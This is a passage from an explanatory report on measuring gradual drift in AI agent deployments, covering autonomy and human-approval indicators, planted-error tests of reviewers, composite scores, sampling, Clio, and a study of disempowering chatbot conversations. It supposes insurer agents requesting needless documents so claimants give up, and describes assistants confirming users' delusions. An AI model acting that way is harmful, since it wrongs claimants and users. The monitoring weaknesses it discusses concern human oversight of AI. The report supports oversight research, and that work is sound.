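Suppose someone at the invented insurer fears that the agents will request extra documents because doing so makes some claimants give up. The share of claims with a document request would rise first, followed by withdrawals. Complaints might never rise, since people who drop a claim often don't complain. A new kind of fraud or a season of complicated claims would also raise the request rate, but the agents would then have a good reason to ask, and the documents should change the settlement about as often as before. The second number to track, after the request rate, is therefore the share of requests that changed the settlement amount.

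Suppose the agents start with 1,500 requests a week, of which 500 change the amount. A year later they make 2,500 requests a week, and still only 500 change the amount. The share has fallen from a third to a fifth, and the additional 1,000 requests have had no visible effect. The remaining innocent explanation is that fraudsters may be dropping claims when an agent asks for proof. Handlers can check this by examining a sample of the withdrawn claims.

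The procedure works for structural changes too. Suppose the agents attach a proposed amount to each of the 1,200 claims they refer every week, and a handler accepts, edits or rejects that amount. The fear is that handlers will stop reading the files, which would reduce the time they spend on each file, the edit rate and the rejection rate. All three would also fall if the agents' proposals had improved.

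*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists these three numbers among the evidence for effective human approval, and adds a test that can distinguish between the two explanations. An evaluator plants proposals that contain a material error, ensures that none can take effect, and counts how many the reviewers detect. Handlers who still read the files will catch about as many planted errors as before, even if the real proposals have improved. Planting 20 errors a week gives the insurer 200 in each ten-week period. That is enough to show a fall in the detection rate from 80% to 60% between two periods, since the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 percentage points.

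### Families of indicators

Most indicators that come out of this procedure belong to one of seven families.

| Indicator | Change it can reveal | What else can move it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mix of actions | A system does more of one thing and less of another | Different cases or users, new features |
| Upper quantiles of run length (how long the longest runs last) | People leave a system alone for longer in its most ambitious uses | Faster models, time spent waiting for other software, an influx of new users |
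| Share of actions with human approval | Decisions pass from people to the system | New default settings, harder tasks |
| Interruptions and overrides | People lose the habit of intervening, or the power to | Better work by the system, harder tasks, impatience |
| Permissions held | A system may do more without asking | Users who tidy up their settings once, permissions that nobody uses |
| Irreversible actions | Mistakes become harder to undo | A new product, security tests mixed in with real use |
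| Results by subgroup | Some people do worse while the average holds | Small groups, changes in who belongs to each group |

Permissions deserve more attention than they usually get, because someone has to grant a permission before a system can use it. If the invented insurer raises the largest claim that agents may settle alone from £2,000 to £5,000, the change appears in the settings file before agents settle any of these larger claims alone. An operator can read its own settings, and researchers can do something similar for an ecosystem by counting the tools that developers publish for agents.

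An operator may deliberately reduce the share of actions that humans approve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that people can't approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them, and recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. An operator who follows this advice should log each relaxation and use the log to work out what share of human approvals it has authorised. Any difference between that share and the actual one is a change that nobody decided on.

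The indicator should count only approvals given before the action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an agent that asks only after doing something irreversible is notifying people, who then have no control. For irreversible actions, a simple share is also too coarse. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), the severity of agents' failures is often heavy-tailed, with most failures harmless and a few catastrophic. The invented insurer should count wrongly cancelled policies separately from emails with typos, even though it can undo neither.

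### Anthropic's study of agent autonomy

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) tracks several of these indicators in real use, drawing on two sources of data. The first is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the company can follow a session from start to finish. The second is its public API, which customers use to connect their own software to its Claude models. The API covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic sees only individual tool calls there (single actions such as running code or sending a message) and cannot reliably link them into sessions.

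In Claude Code, the unit is the turn, which lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

| Measure in Claude Code | From | To | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median turn | about 45 seconds | about 45 seconds | Over several months, within a range of 40 to 55 seconds |
| 99.9th percentile of turns | under 25 minutes | over 45 minutes | Late September 2025 to early January 2026 |
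| Sessions with full auto-approval | about 20% | over 40% | Users with fewer than 50 sessions, and with 750 |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% | Users with around 10 sessions, and more experienced users |
| Human interventions per session, Anthropic's own staff | 5.4 | 3.3 | August to December |

The trend was in the 99.9th percentile, the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds. The median was stable, as was nearly every other percentile below the 99th, so anyone watching only the median would have missed the change. The average wouldn't have been much better. If the ten longest turns in 10,000 each grow from 25 to 45 minutes, the average turn grows by 1.2 seconds.

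However, extreme quantiles take a lot of data to estimate. Only ten of the hypothetical insurer's 10,000 weekly claims lie above the 99.9th percentile, so the estimated percentile would vary widely from week to week. The insurer could instead fix the threshold at the percentile's baseline value and count the claims that exceed it. It would expect 10 ± 3 a week, or 130 ± 11 a quarter, so a doubling would be obvious within the quarter.

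The figures on approval and interruption show why it helps to read indicators together. As users gain experience, they make more use of full auto-approval, which lets Claude act without asking them to confirm each step, but they also interrupt more. Anthropic concludes that they change how they supervise, from approving each action and rarely having to interrupt to letting the agent run and stepping in when something needs correcting. Someone who tracked only auto-approval might conclude instead that people stop supervising once they feel comfortable.

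This reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users interrupt fewer than 10% of turns. Many interruptions also have little to do with oversight. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason for interrupting was to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 14% because the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Anthropic itself mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input.

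Comparing people by experience also has a problem. The auto-approval data cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have switched on auto-approval in their first week. Following the same users over time would show whether individuals change.

Interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, which could mean that people were paying less attention, like the officers who stopped overriding their score. But the success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same months, so better work by the agent is the more likely explanation. This evidence is weaker because Claude also judged which tasks were hard and which had succeeded.

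Claude can also stop on its own to ask a question, much as the insurer's agents refer a claim. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than people interrupted it. An operator should track these stops separately from interruptions, because if Claude stopped to ask less often, people would have to notice more problems without being prompted.

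### Safeguards, human involvement and the study's limits

Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API and had Claude classify them. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. When staff checked the classifications by hand, they found that Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no human involvement, but that it sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

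Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of calls on highly complex ones, so a shift toward harder tasks would lower the overall figure even if the rate at each level of complexity stayed the same.

The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose until mid-January, then declined somewhat. Anthropic suggests that people came back from the holidays to more tightly defined work, and that newcomers changed the distribution, since the user base doubled between January and mid-February. The second effect can be large. If one in a thousand turns by established users exceeds 45 minutes and no newcomer's turn does, then once newcomers account for half of all turns, only one turn in two thousand exceeds 45 minutes. The 99.9th percentile falls even though established users have not changed their behaviour. Growth in users would also have held the percentile down during the autumn,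 so the rise among established users may have been steeper than the published curve.

Outside data give another reason for caution about run length. *AI Agent Autonomy*, a vendor analysis by jellyfishresearch of Claude Code use among its client companies, reports a median turn of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. These figures include idle time, and one agent in a small sample was counted as working for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build to finish. The vendor also saw the longest turns jump when a new model, Opus 4.7, came out, whereas Anthropic's curve rose smoothly through model releases. Anthropic had taken that smoothness as a sign that growing trust and more ambitious tasks were contributing as well as better models, but this inference may hold only for the months it studied.

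Anthropic lists further limits. It sees only its own customers, and Claude Code users overwhelmingly write software, a field where an agent's output is unusually easy to test. Customers may review actions later in ways the company can't see. Some of the riskiest calls were probably security tests. Agents that make many calls in a row, as coding agents do, carry more weight in the sample than agents that finish in a few.

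### What later data added

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and shows how quickly a mix of actions can change. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while operating software grew from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together grew from about 10% to 20%. The study also measures who makes decisions, using a classifier that lists the meaningful decisions in a session and attributes each to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) and 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). This split is a better indicator of delegation than a count of approvals, because approving a command is a much smaller decision than choosing the goal. The study reports the split as a seven-month average,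 so it can serve as a baseline but does not yet show a trend.

In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success (hard evidence such as passing tests) 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Both rates rose over the seven months and the gap stayed the same, which is reassuring. However, the study leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. If work moves from interactive sessions to unattended ones, human control can decline overall even while every indicator of it within interactive sessions holds steady. The share of work that falls outside the measurement is therefore also worth tracking.

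Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that let Claude run certain commands without asking. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off altogether.

Users who did see the prompts approved 97% of them, but the approval rate can't distinguish between people clicking without reading and nearly all the commands being safe. Anthropic investigated this with a version of the planted-error test. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more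 prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less than real users would. Anthropic also published the result in support of replacing the prompts with an automated check. Even so, the drop is strong evidence that people stop reading. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so approval rates should at least be split by the kind of decision.

Given these results, the move away from step-by-step approval in the February study looks like a smaller loss of oversight, because many of those approvals provided little oversight. From 14 August, new sessions on several subscription plans use the automated check by default, so any chart of human approvals will show a sudden drop caused by a product decision.

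### One score or many

A team that works through ten feared changes may end up with twenty indicators, and its managers will want one number. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008), which deals mainly with country rankings, lists advantages of combining indicators into a composite score. The score is easier to interpret than a long list, makes progress over time easy to follow, and helps to communicate with people who will never read the details.

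When a change affects many indicators slightly and in the same direction, a composite can detect it sooner than any single indicator. For example, if twelve independent indicators each move by one standard deviation in the bad direction, none is convincing alone, but their average moves by $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.5$ of its own standard deviations, which is hard to dismiss as chance.

An ordinary weighted average can hide changes when its components move in opposite directions because, as the handbook explains, a surplus in one dimension can offset a deficit in another. Suppose the invented insurer's handlers check 60% of large claims and catch half of the errors in those they check. Managers then tell the same team to check 80%, and with less time for each claim the handlers catch only 30%. An oversight score that averages the two figures is 55 both before and after the change. But the share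 of faulty large claims that handlers catch falls from 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% to 0.8 × 0.3 = 24%, assuming that errors are equally common in the claims they don't check. Multiplying makes sense here because handlers must check a claim before they can catch an error in it. Averages rarely have such a justification, and the handbook calls weights, including equal ones, "essentially value judgements".

The stability index that Rath proposes for groups of agents shows how a composite can hide a large decline in one of its parts. The index has twelve components in four groups, weighted 0.30 for consistent responses, 0.25 for tool use, 0.25 for coordination between agents and 0.20 for behavioural boundaries. A value of 1 means perfect stability, and the alarm goes off only if the index stays below 0.75. Rath calls the rate of human intervention the ultimate drift indicator, but it is one of three components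 in the last group, so its weight is under 0.07. If that component's score fell to zero and all the others stayed perfect, the index would still be 0.93. Any one of the last three groups could fall to zero without setting off the alarm, because the index would still be 0.75 or 0.80. In Rath's simulations the components decline together, which is when a composite works best.

Even a summary of a single family can conceal a lot. A standard measure of the difference between two mixes of actions, $p$ and $q$, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

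$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac12 \sum_a p_a \log_2 \frac{p_a}{m_a} + \tfrac12 \sum_a q_a \log_2 \frac{q_a}{m_a}, \qquad m_a = \tfrac12 (p_a + q_a).$$

The divergence is 0 for identical mixes of actions and 1 for mixes with no action in common. When the insurer's referral rate falls by a quarter, from 12% to 9%, the divergence is only 0.0017. A rise from 9% to 12% gives the same value.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) scored 15 models on twelve measures and found a sensible compromise for combining them. Their overall score averages consistency, predictability and robustness but leaves out safety, because an average would obscure catastrophic harm by an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time. They treat any deterioration in safety as a breach of a hard constraint. Their separate safety score is itself a composite, calculated as one minus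 the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. With their severity weights of 1 for high and 0.25 for low, an agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a low-severity violation in 4%.

An operator can still give managers a composite score in the monthly report, as long as each indicator behind it keeps its own baseline and alarm. At the hypothetical insurer, a fall in the share of planted errors that handlers catch should start an investigation even if the composite score is at a record high.

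## Collecting aggregate data without reading every record

Some indicators, such as the invented insurer's referral rate, need only a database query. Others, such as whether an agent had a good reason to ask for another document, require reading the text. At five minutes per claim, a staff reading 10,000 claims a week would need 833 hours, the work of about 22 full-time employees. An operator can instead have a language model read the records, label them, and pass on only counts and summaries.

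### Logging and sampling

For most counts, an operator needs only a short entry per decision: the kind of case, the date, the action, the amount, whether a human intervened, and the versions of the model and its instructions. A full trace, with every model call, tool call and intermediate step, is far larger. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) advise companies to log at a useful level of detail instead of keeping every step, and to monitor high-stakes deployments more heavily. They cite network security, where engineers with too much traffic began logging a sample, such as one packet in 1,000.

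Sampling some cases more heavily than others distorts the raw percentages. Suppose the insurer's labelling model reads all 200 claims above £10,000 each week and a random 5% of the other 9,800, which is 490. It finds an unnecessary document request in 20 of the large claims and 10 of the small ones, or 4.3% of the claims it read. But each small claim in the sample stands for 20 claims, so the estimate for all claims is (20 + 10 × 20)/10,000 = 2.2%. In general, if $y_i$ is 1 for a record with the label and 0 otherwise, and $q_i$ is the probability that record $i$ entered the sample, the estimated share among all $N$ records is

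$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} \frac{y_i}{q_i}.$$

If the insurer later reads 10% of small claims, the raw percentage will drop to about 3.4% even if the agents don't change, while the weighted estimate stays at 2.2%. The operator should therefore store $q_i$ with every sampled record.

Weighting cannot correct the bias in a self-selected sample, such as claims with complaints or conversations with ratings, because nobody knows the probability $q_i$ that each record would be included.

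### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system that Anthropic uses to study how people use its Claude assistant. Clio processes a sample of conversations in six steps:

1. It extracts "facets" from each conversation. It computes some directly, such as the number of turns, and has a model write others, such as the topic, while leaving out private details.
2. It turns one text facet into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts texts with similar meanings close together. An algorithm called k-means then forms groups by assigning each text to the nearest of $k$ centres, moving each centre to the average of its group, and repeating.
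3. It discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model reads sample conversations from each remaining cluster and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any cluster whose summary still contains private information.
6. It arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad themes down to thousands of narrow ones, for analysts to browse.

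Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic chats whose topics they knew. It put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. That is accurate enough to rank common uses, but not to measure a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 conversations, because the 6% of chats in the wrong category would far outnumber the real cases.

Clustering works best for finding things nobody thought to look for. In one case, Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found a coordinated operation, and removed it.

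Cluster sizes are a poor basis for measuring trends. The algorithm forms new groups on each run, and several clusters may describe the same behaviour, so a cluster can shrink just because some of its conversations moved into a neighbouring one. It is better to use clusters to discover behaviours, then write a fixed question about each behaviour and have the model answer it for every sampled record.

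### Minimum group sizes

Clio sets separate minimums for the number of conversations and the number of accounts in a cluster, because one person could produce 200 conversations alone. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from summaries like Clio's, gives a cluster of fewer than 50 chats as an example of one too small to keep.

Tamkin and colleagues explain that free text is hard to protect with formal guarantees such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one person's data can affect what is published. They instead use several layers of protection and test them. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, none of the final clusters contained private information. An audit of that size can't rule out rare leaks, and they acknowledge that several layers could fail on the same case.

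A minimum also hides rare and new behaviours. If a behaviour occurs in 0.076% of conversations, a sample needs about 66,000 conversations to be expected to contain 50 examples. At the invented insurer, a new behaviour that affects 30 claims a week would never appear in a weekly report with a minimum of 50, but it would appear in a four-weekly report, with 120 claims. The insurer also has to prevent readers from working out hidden counts by subtraction. If it publishes a total of 1,000 claims and groups that add up to 970, anyone can work out that the hidden group has 30.

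When Anthropic's safety team looks for abuse, it runs Clio without the minimum sizes or the final privacy check. The team can trace results back to accounts, but only a small number of authorised staff may see the results. An operator could likewise separate reports that circulate widely from investigations that need detail.

### Measuring disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used this approach to measure a slow harm that outcome measures miss. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the study mostly measures disempowerment potential, meaning the potential for a conversation to have one of these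 effects. It has three forms:

- **Reality distortion potential:** the user could come away with false beliefs. In a severe case, the assistant confirms a delusion, for instance about a government plot.
- **Value judgment distortion potential:** the user leaves moral judgments to the assistant. In a severe case, they do so systematically and trust its verdicts over their own.
- **Action distortion potential:** the user hands over decisions that depend on personal values. In a severe case, this covers many decisions in many areas of life.

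The study also rates four "amplifying factors" that could make harm more likely: the user treats the assistant as an authority, is emotionally attached to it, depends on it, or is vulnerable, such as when in a crisis.

The main dataset is a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and those in which users had malicious aims. That left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe on every scale.

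Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe cases of the other two forms were rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability.

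The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that the assistant had drafted. They found signs of harm related to reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of harm related to actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret something seldom return to the same conversation to mention it.

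About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of all use. A modest shift in topics could therefore change the overall rate considerably.

To validate the labels, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus 4.5 chose the same level 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because an error of one level can turn a moderate case into a severe one. The 50 conversations were all in English and came from a different dataset of user-rated conversations. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

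### The rise in user feedback

A single week of data cannot show a trend, and Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. To look further back, Sharma and colleagues used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which the company keeps for longer. They classified 563,612 of these, about 43,000 for each month from October 2024 to October 2025 and a smaller number from November.

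The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Amplifying factors also became more common, especially vulnerability, which reached the moderate level in about 4% of conversations by November. Signs of actual reality distortion rose to about 1% by August, then partly declined. These levels cannot be compared with the December rates, because people who rate conversations differ from people who don't, and may be especially likely to rate very good or very bad ones.

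Users gave positive ratings 79.8% of the time overall, and more often than that in conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any of the three forms. Ratings were also above the baseline when users had apparently adopted a false belief. They were well below it only when there were signs of actual harm to value judgments or actions, which often included expressions of regret. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, so these figures can't establish that users prefer being disempowered. They do show that user ratings are a poor way to detect disempowerment. Between October 2024 and October 2025, the overall share of positive ratings rose from 75.7% to 83.7%, while disempowerment potential also rose.

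Sharma and colleagues decline to name a cause for the rise. It roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the rate climbed over several months, and the new models alone should have caused a sudden jump. The mix of subjects also shifted towards high-risk ones, but this can't explain the whole rise because rates increased within those subjects too.

A change in the users is harder to rule out. They may have become more willing to disclose personal problems, or more vulnerable people may have started to give ratings. Better models could also have changed who gives ratings. Suppose that 757 of 1,000 ratings from October 2024 are positive, and that a better model eliminates 96 of the negative ones, all from people annoyed by failed answers. The positive share rises to 757/904, or 83.7%, the same as the actual share a year later, and the share of every other kind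 of conversation becomes about 11% larger. This effect could contribute to a rise in disempowerment potential, but would not by itself explain a rise of more than about a tenth of the starting level.

The data can't separate these possibilities because the models, the users and the decision to leave a rating all changed together. An operator that wants a better baseline can label a random sample every week from the start and keep the counts after it deletes the conversations. It should also keep some of the text, with permission, in case it replaces the labelling model.

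### How many records a rare rate needs

The study uses the Wilson score method for its confidence intervals in the December data, which suits rare events. For an observed share $\hat p$ in a sample of $n$, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

With $\hat p = 0.00076$ and $n = 1{,}499{,}397$, it runs from 0.072% to 0.081%. Smaller samples would have given much vaguer answers.

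| Conversations sampled | Severe cases found | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 8 | 0.04% to 0.16% |
| 100,000 | 76 | 0.061% to 0.095% |
| 1,499,397 | about 1,140 | 0.072% to 0.081% |

A sample of 1,000 would have a 47% chance of containing no severe case at all.

The precision of an estimated rate depends almost entirely on the number of cases found. With $k$ cases, the margin of error is roughly $1.96/\sqrt{k}$ of the rate, so a margin of 10% requires 384 cases, or about 505,000 conversations at this rate. The invented insurer would have to label every claim for almost a year to reach that precision. An operator comparing two periods needs about 370,000 records from each to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of a quarter, from 0.076% to 0.095%, at the usual 5% significance level. A small operator will learn more from a more common indicator, such as moderate cases or an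 action that tends to precede the rare harm.

The interval covers only sampling error, and labelling errors can easily be larger. Sharma and colleagues ran both the screening model and the full classification on 5,000 rated conversations. The screening model discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full classification marked as having moderate or severe disempowerment potential. If it discarded the same share of conversations with severe reality distortion in December, the rate without screening would have been 0.086%, which is outside the interval.

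False alarms matter even more. Let $a$ be the true share of cases, $d$ the share of true cases that the model detects, and $f$ the share of other records that it wrongly flags. The share it flags is then

$$m = (1-a)f + ad, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = \frac{m-f}{d-f}.$$

Suppose the model detects 88% of true cases and wrongly flags one ordinary conversation in 2,000. With $m$ at 0.076%, the true share would be only 0.03%, and about two-thirds of the flagged conversations would be false alarms. To show directly that false alarms are rarer than one in 10,000, people would have to check about 30,000 ordinary conversations and find no false alarms. If privacy rules allow it, checking a few hundred flagged conversations and counting how many are real takes much less work.

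### Estimating a share when single cases are unclear

The same equation can estimate a share even when nobody can tell which individual records belong to it. Suppose the invented insurer's handlers must write a note explaining each decision, and managers want to know how many of these notes an AI now writes. No detector can reliably judge a three-sentence note. But the notes as a whole are a mixture,

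$$M = (1-a)P + aQ,$$

where $P$ is the distribution of words in notes that people write, $Q$ is the distribution in AI-written notes, and $a$ is the AI-written share. The insurer can estimate $P$ from notes that predate AI tools and $Q$ by having a model write notes on old claims.

Suppose the word "comprehensive" appears in 2% of human notes and 12% of AI notes, and now appears in 5% of all notes. Then $a$ = (5 − 2)/(12 − 2) = 30%. A note that contains the word still has a 28% chance of being human, so it would be unfair to confront its author. The estimate for the whole collection is more useful. With 2,000 notes, its margin of error is about 10 percentage points, and more words can narrow it. The analyst then chooses the $a$ that makes the whole set of notes $x_1, \dots, x_n$ most probable:

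$$\hat a = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\big[(1-a)P(x_i) + aQ(x_i)\big].$$

*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) introduced this approach for peer reviews, researchers' assessments of each other's papers. It found that after ChatGPT came out, a small but significant fraction of the reviews at several AI conferences contained substantial AI modifications, beyond spelling and grammar corrections. Reviews for the *Nature* family of journals showed no such change. This strengthens the result, because a general shift in how scientists write should have affected those reviews too.

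The estimate is accurate only if $P$ and $Q$ are. If handlers pick up the word from AI text and use it in 3% of the notes they write themselves, the same 5% implies a true share of 22%, not 30%. An unaffected comparison group, like the journals, is the best protection against this mistake.

### Costs and access to records

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. At that rate, the invented insurer could process all its claims for about $5 a week. But an agent's full trace can be far longer than a chat. If a trace runs to 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and the labelling model costs $1 per million tokens, labelling would cost 50 cents a claim. That comes to $5,000 a week to label all the claims, or $250 to label a 5% sample.

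Participants in the NIST workshops that Rao and colleagues report on named cost as a barrier to monitoring, especially for lengthy agent tasks, and suggested that some organisations may avoid monitoring because of it. Srikumar and Nguyen likewise argue that logging every step its agents take would give a bank impractical storage and processing costs. They are mainly concerned with catching failures as they happen, which requires checks on all traffic. But Anthropic cut the computing overhead of its real-time safety classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a thorough one only on what the light check flagged. Monitoring for slow drift is cheaper still, because an operator can label a sample overnight or at the end of the week instead of checking everything in real time.

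Access is often the harder problem, because no single company holds all the records. At the invented insurer, they might be split like this:

| Party | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider | Instructions to the model, its answers, the model version | The final payment, complaints and appeals |
| Insurer | Claims, payments, complaints, handlers' overrides | How the provider changes or serves the model |
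| Provider of a document-checking tool | Requests to its tool and the results | Why the agent asked and what it did next |

Rao and colleagues describe the same fragmentation in practice. Developers often don't know how people use their models unless the companies that deploy them share that information. Sharing can be illegal without consent if activity logs contain personal data, and privacy commitments to business customers can also prevent it. Even within one organisation, logs may be scattered across many servers. The published evidence also has gaps. The usage findings in the Clio paper, for example, leave out business customers.

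Srikumar and Nguyen propose a shared format, with built-in privacy protections, for recording which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed. Companies that work together can also sample the same records without exchanging whole logs. Suppose the insurer and its suppliers all see the same claim numbers and apply the same hash function, which turns each number into a scrambled but repeatable one. If each company keeps only claims whose results fall in the lowest 5% of the range, they all keep the same claims. They can then combine their entries for those claims, as far as the law and their contracts allow, and publish only counts above the minimum group size.

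Some activity leaves no record with the operator. Rao and colleagues note that employees with approved AI tools may still put some questions to AI services through personal accounts. If the insurer's handlers did this, its logs could suggest that they were relying less on AI when they had only moved to tools it can't monitor. A short anonymous staff survey would be a cheap way to check.

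## Keeping measurements comparable over months and years

An indicator depends on both the system and the way it is measured, which includes the people who rate cases, the model that labels them and the rules for what the log counts. Few operators keep all of these the same for a year, because staff leave, providers retire models and engineers rewrite logging code. If the new raters, model or rules are stricter than the old ones, the indicator can show a decline that never happened or hide a real improvement.

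### Human raters

*Reliability of AI Agents*, a working paper from October (Zhang and Esposito, 2026), reports a hidden improvement as its main finding. The firm micro1, which recruits people for AI-training and other remote work, uses an AI agent to hold live job interviews by voice and video. Between March and August 2026, reviewers at the firm watched 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, roughly one batch every two weeks, and scored each on nine aspects, such as latency, audio quality and the structure of the conversation. Zhang and Esposito averaged the nine scores into an index, expressed in standard deviations across recordings.

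The raw index was flat, with a trend of 0.002 standard deviations a month. But reviewer A had worked alone until 21 May, when reviewer B began scoring about half of every batch. B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations below A's on the same batches. When adjusted for the reviewers, the index rose by 0.53 standard deviations between the end of March and 10 August. From 9 May, the adjusted index rose by 0.48, but the change in reviewers offset 0.34 of that, so the raw average rose by only 0.13 (figures are rounded).

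The model behind the adjustment is short. The score that rater $r$ gives to case $i$ in week $t$ is

$$y_{irt} = \theta_t + \gamma_r + \varepsilon_{irt},$$

where $\theta_t$ is the state of the system that week, $\gamma_r$ is the rater's severity (negative for a strict rater) and $\varepsilon_{irt}$ is noise, including how difficult the case happened to be. Apart from deliberate repairs, the state moves by a random step each week:

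$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta_t, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\eta_t) = q.$$

If rater $r$ scores a share $s_{rt}$ of the batch, the batch average is $\theta_t + \sum_r s_{rt}\gamma_r$ plus noise. A rater with a severity of −0.79 who starts scoring half the batch therefore lowers the average by about 0.4, regardless of any change in the system.

Overlap between raters makes it possible to separate $\theta_t$ from $\gamma_r$. Suppose handler A at the invented insurer marks each claim in a random sample of settled claims out of 100, and the January average is 70. In June, A and B split the sample at random, and the average is again 70, but A's half averages 74 and B's half 66. Both halves contain the same mix of claims, settled by the same agents in the same month, so the 8-point gap must come from B marking more strictly than A. Measured by A's marks, the agents have improved by 4 points since January.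 If A had left in May and B had marked the June sample alone, the average would have been 66, and there would have been no way to tell whether the agents had got worse or B was strict. A and C can also be compared without ever marking the same batch if A overlaps with B in spring and B overlaps with C in autumn.

The adjustment requires that raters get comparable cases and that each rater's severity stays constant. Reviewer B was stricter in all nine batches that both of micro1's reviewers scored, but the gap ranged from 0.53 to 0.90, more variation than chance would explain. The adjustment is good enough for measuring a trend over months, but too rough for estimating the level of a single batch. Reviewer A's scores alone, which need no adjustment, rose by 0.124 a month, compared with 0.102 for the adjusted index. If both reviewers had become more lenient together, it would not be possible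 to detect this from either figure.

Each reviewer also needs a separate correction for each measure. Reviewer B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than reviewer A on latency, where a reviewer has to judge how long a pause is too long, but the two agreed about whether the video froze. B flagged critical failures less often than A, by 2.2 percentage points.

The rise of 0.53 agrees in direction with the support tickets about interviews, which fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. But this is a preliminary paper about one agent at one firm, and two people gave nearly all the scores. The mix of applicants also changed, with referrals supplying 79% of applicants to jobs posted in April and 44% in August. Zhang and Esposito couldn't adjust for this because the recordings contain no information about candidates. The adjusted rate of critical failures rose from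 2.8% to 6.3% in May, then fell to 2.5%, so the agent became more reliable as measured by the index, but not for every kind of failure.

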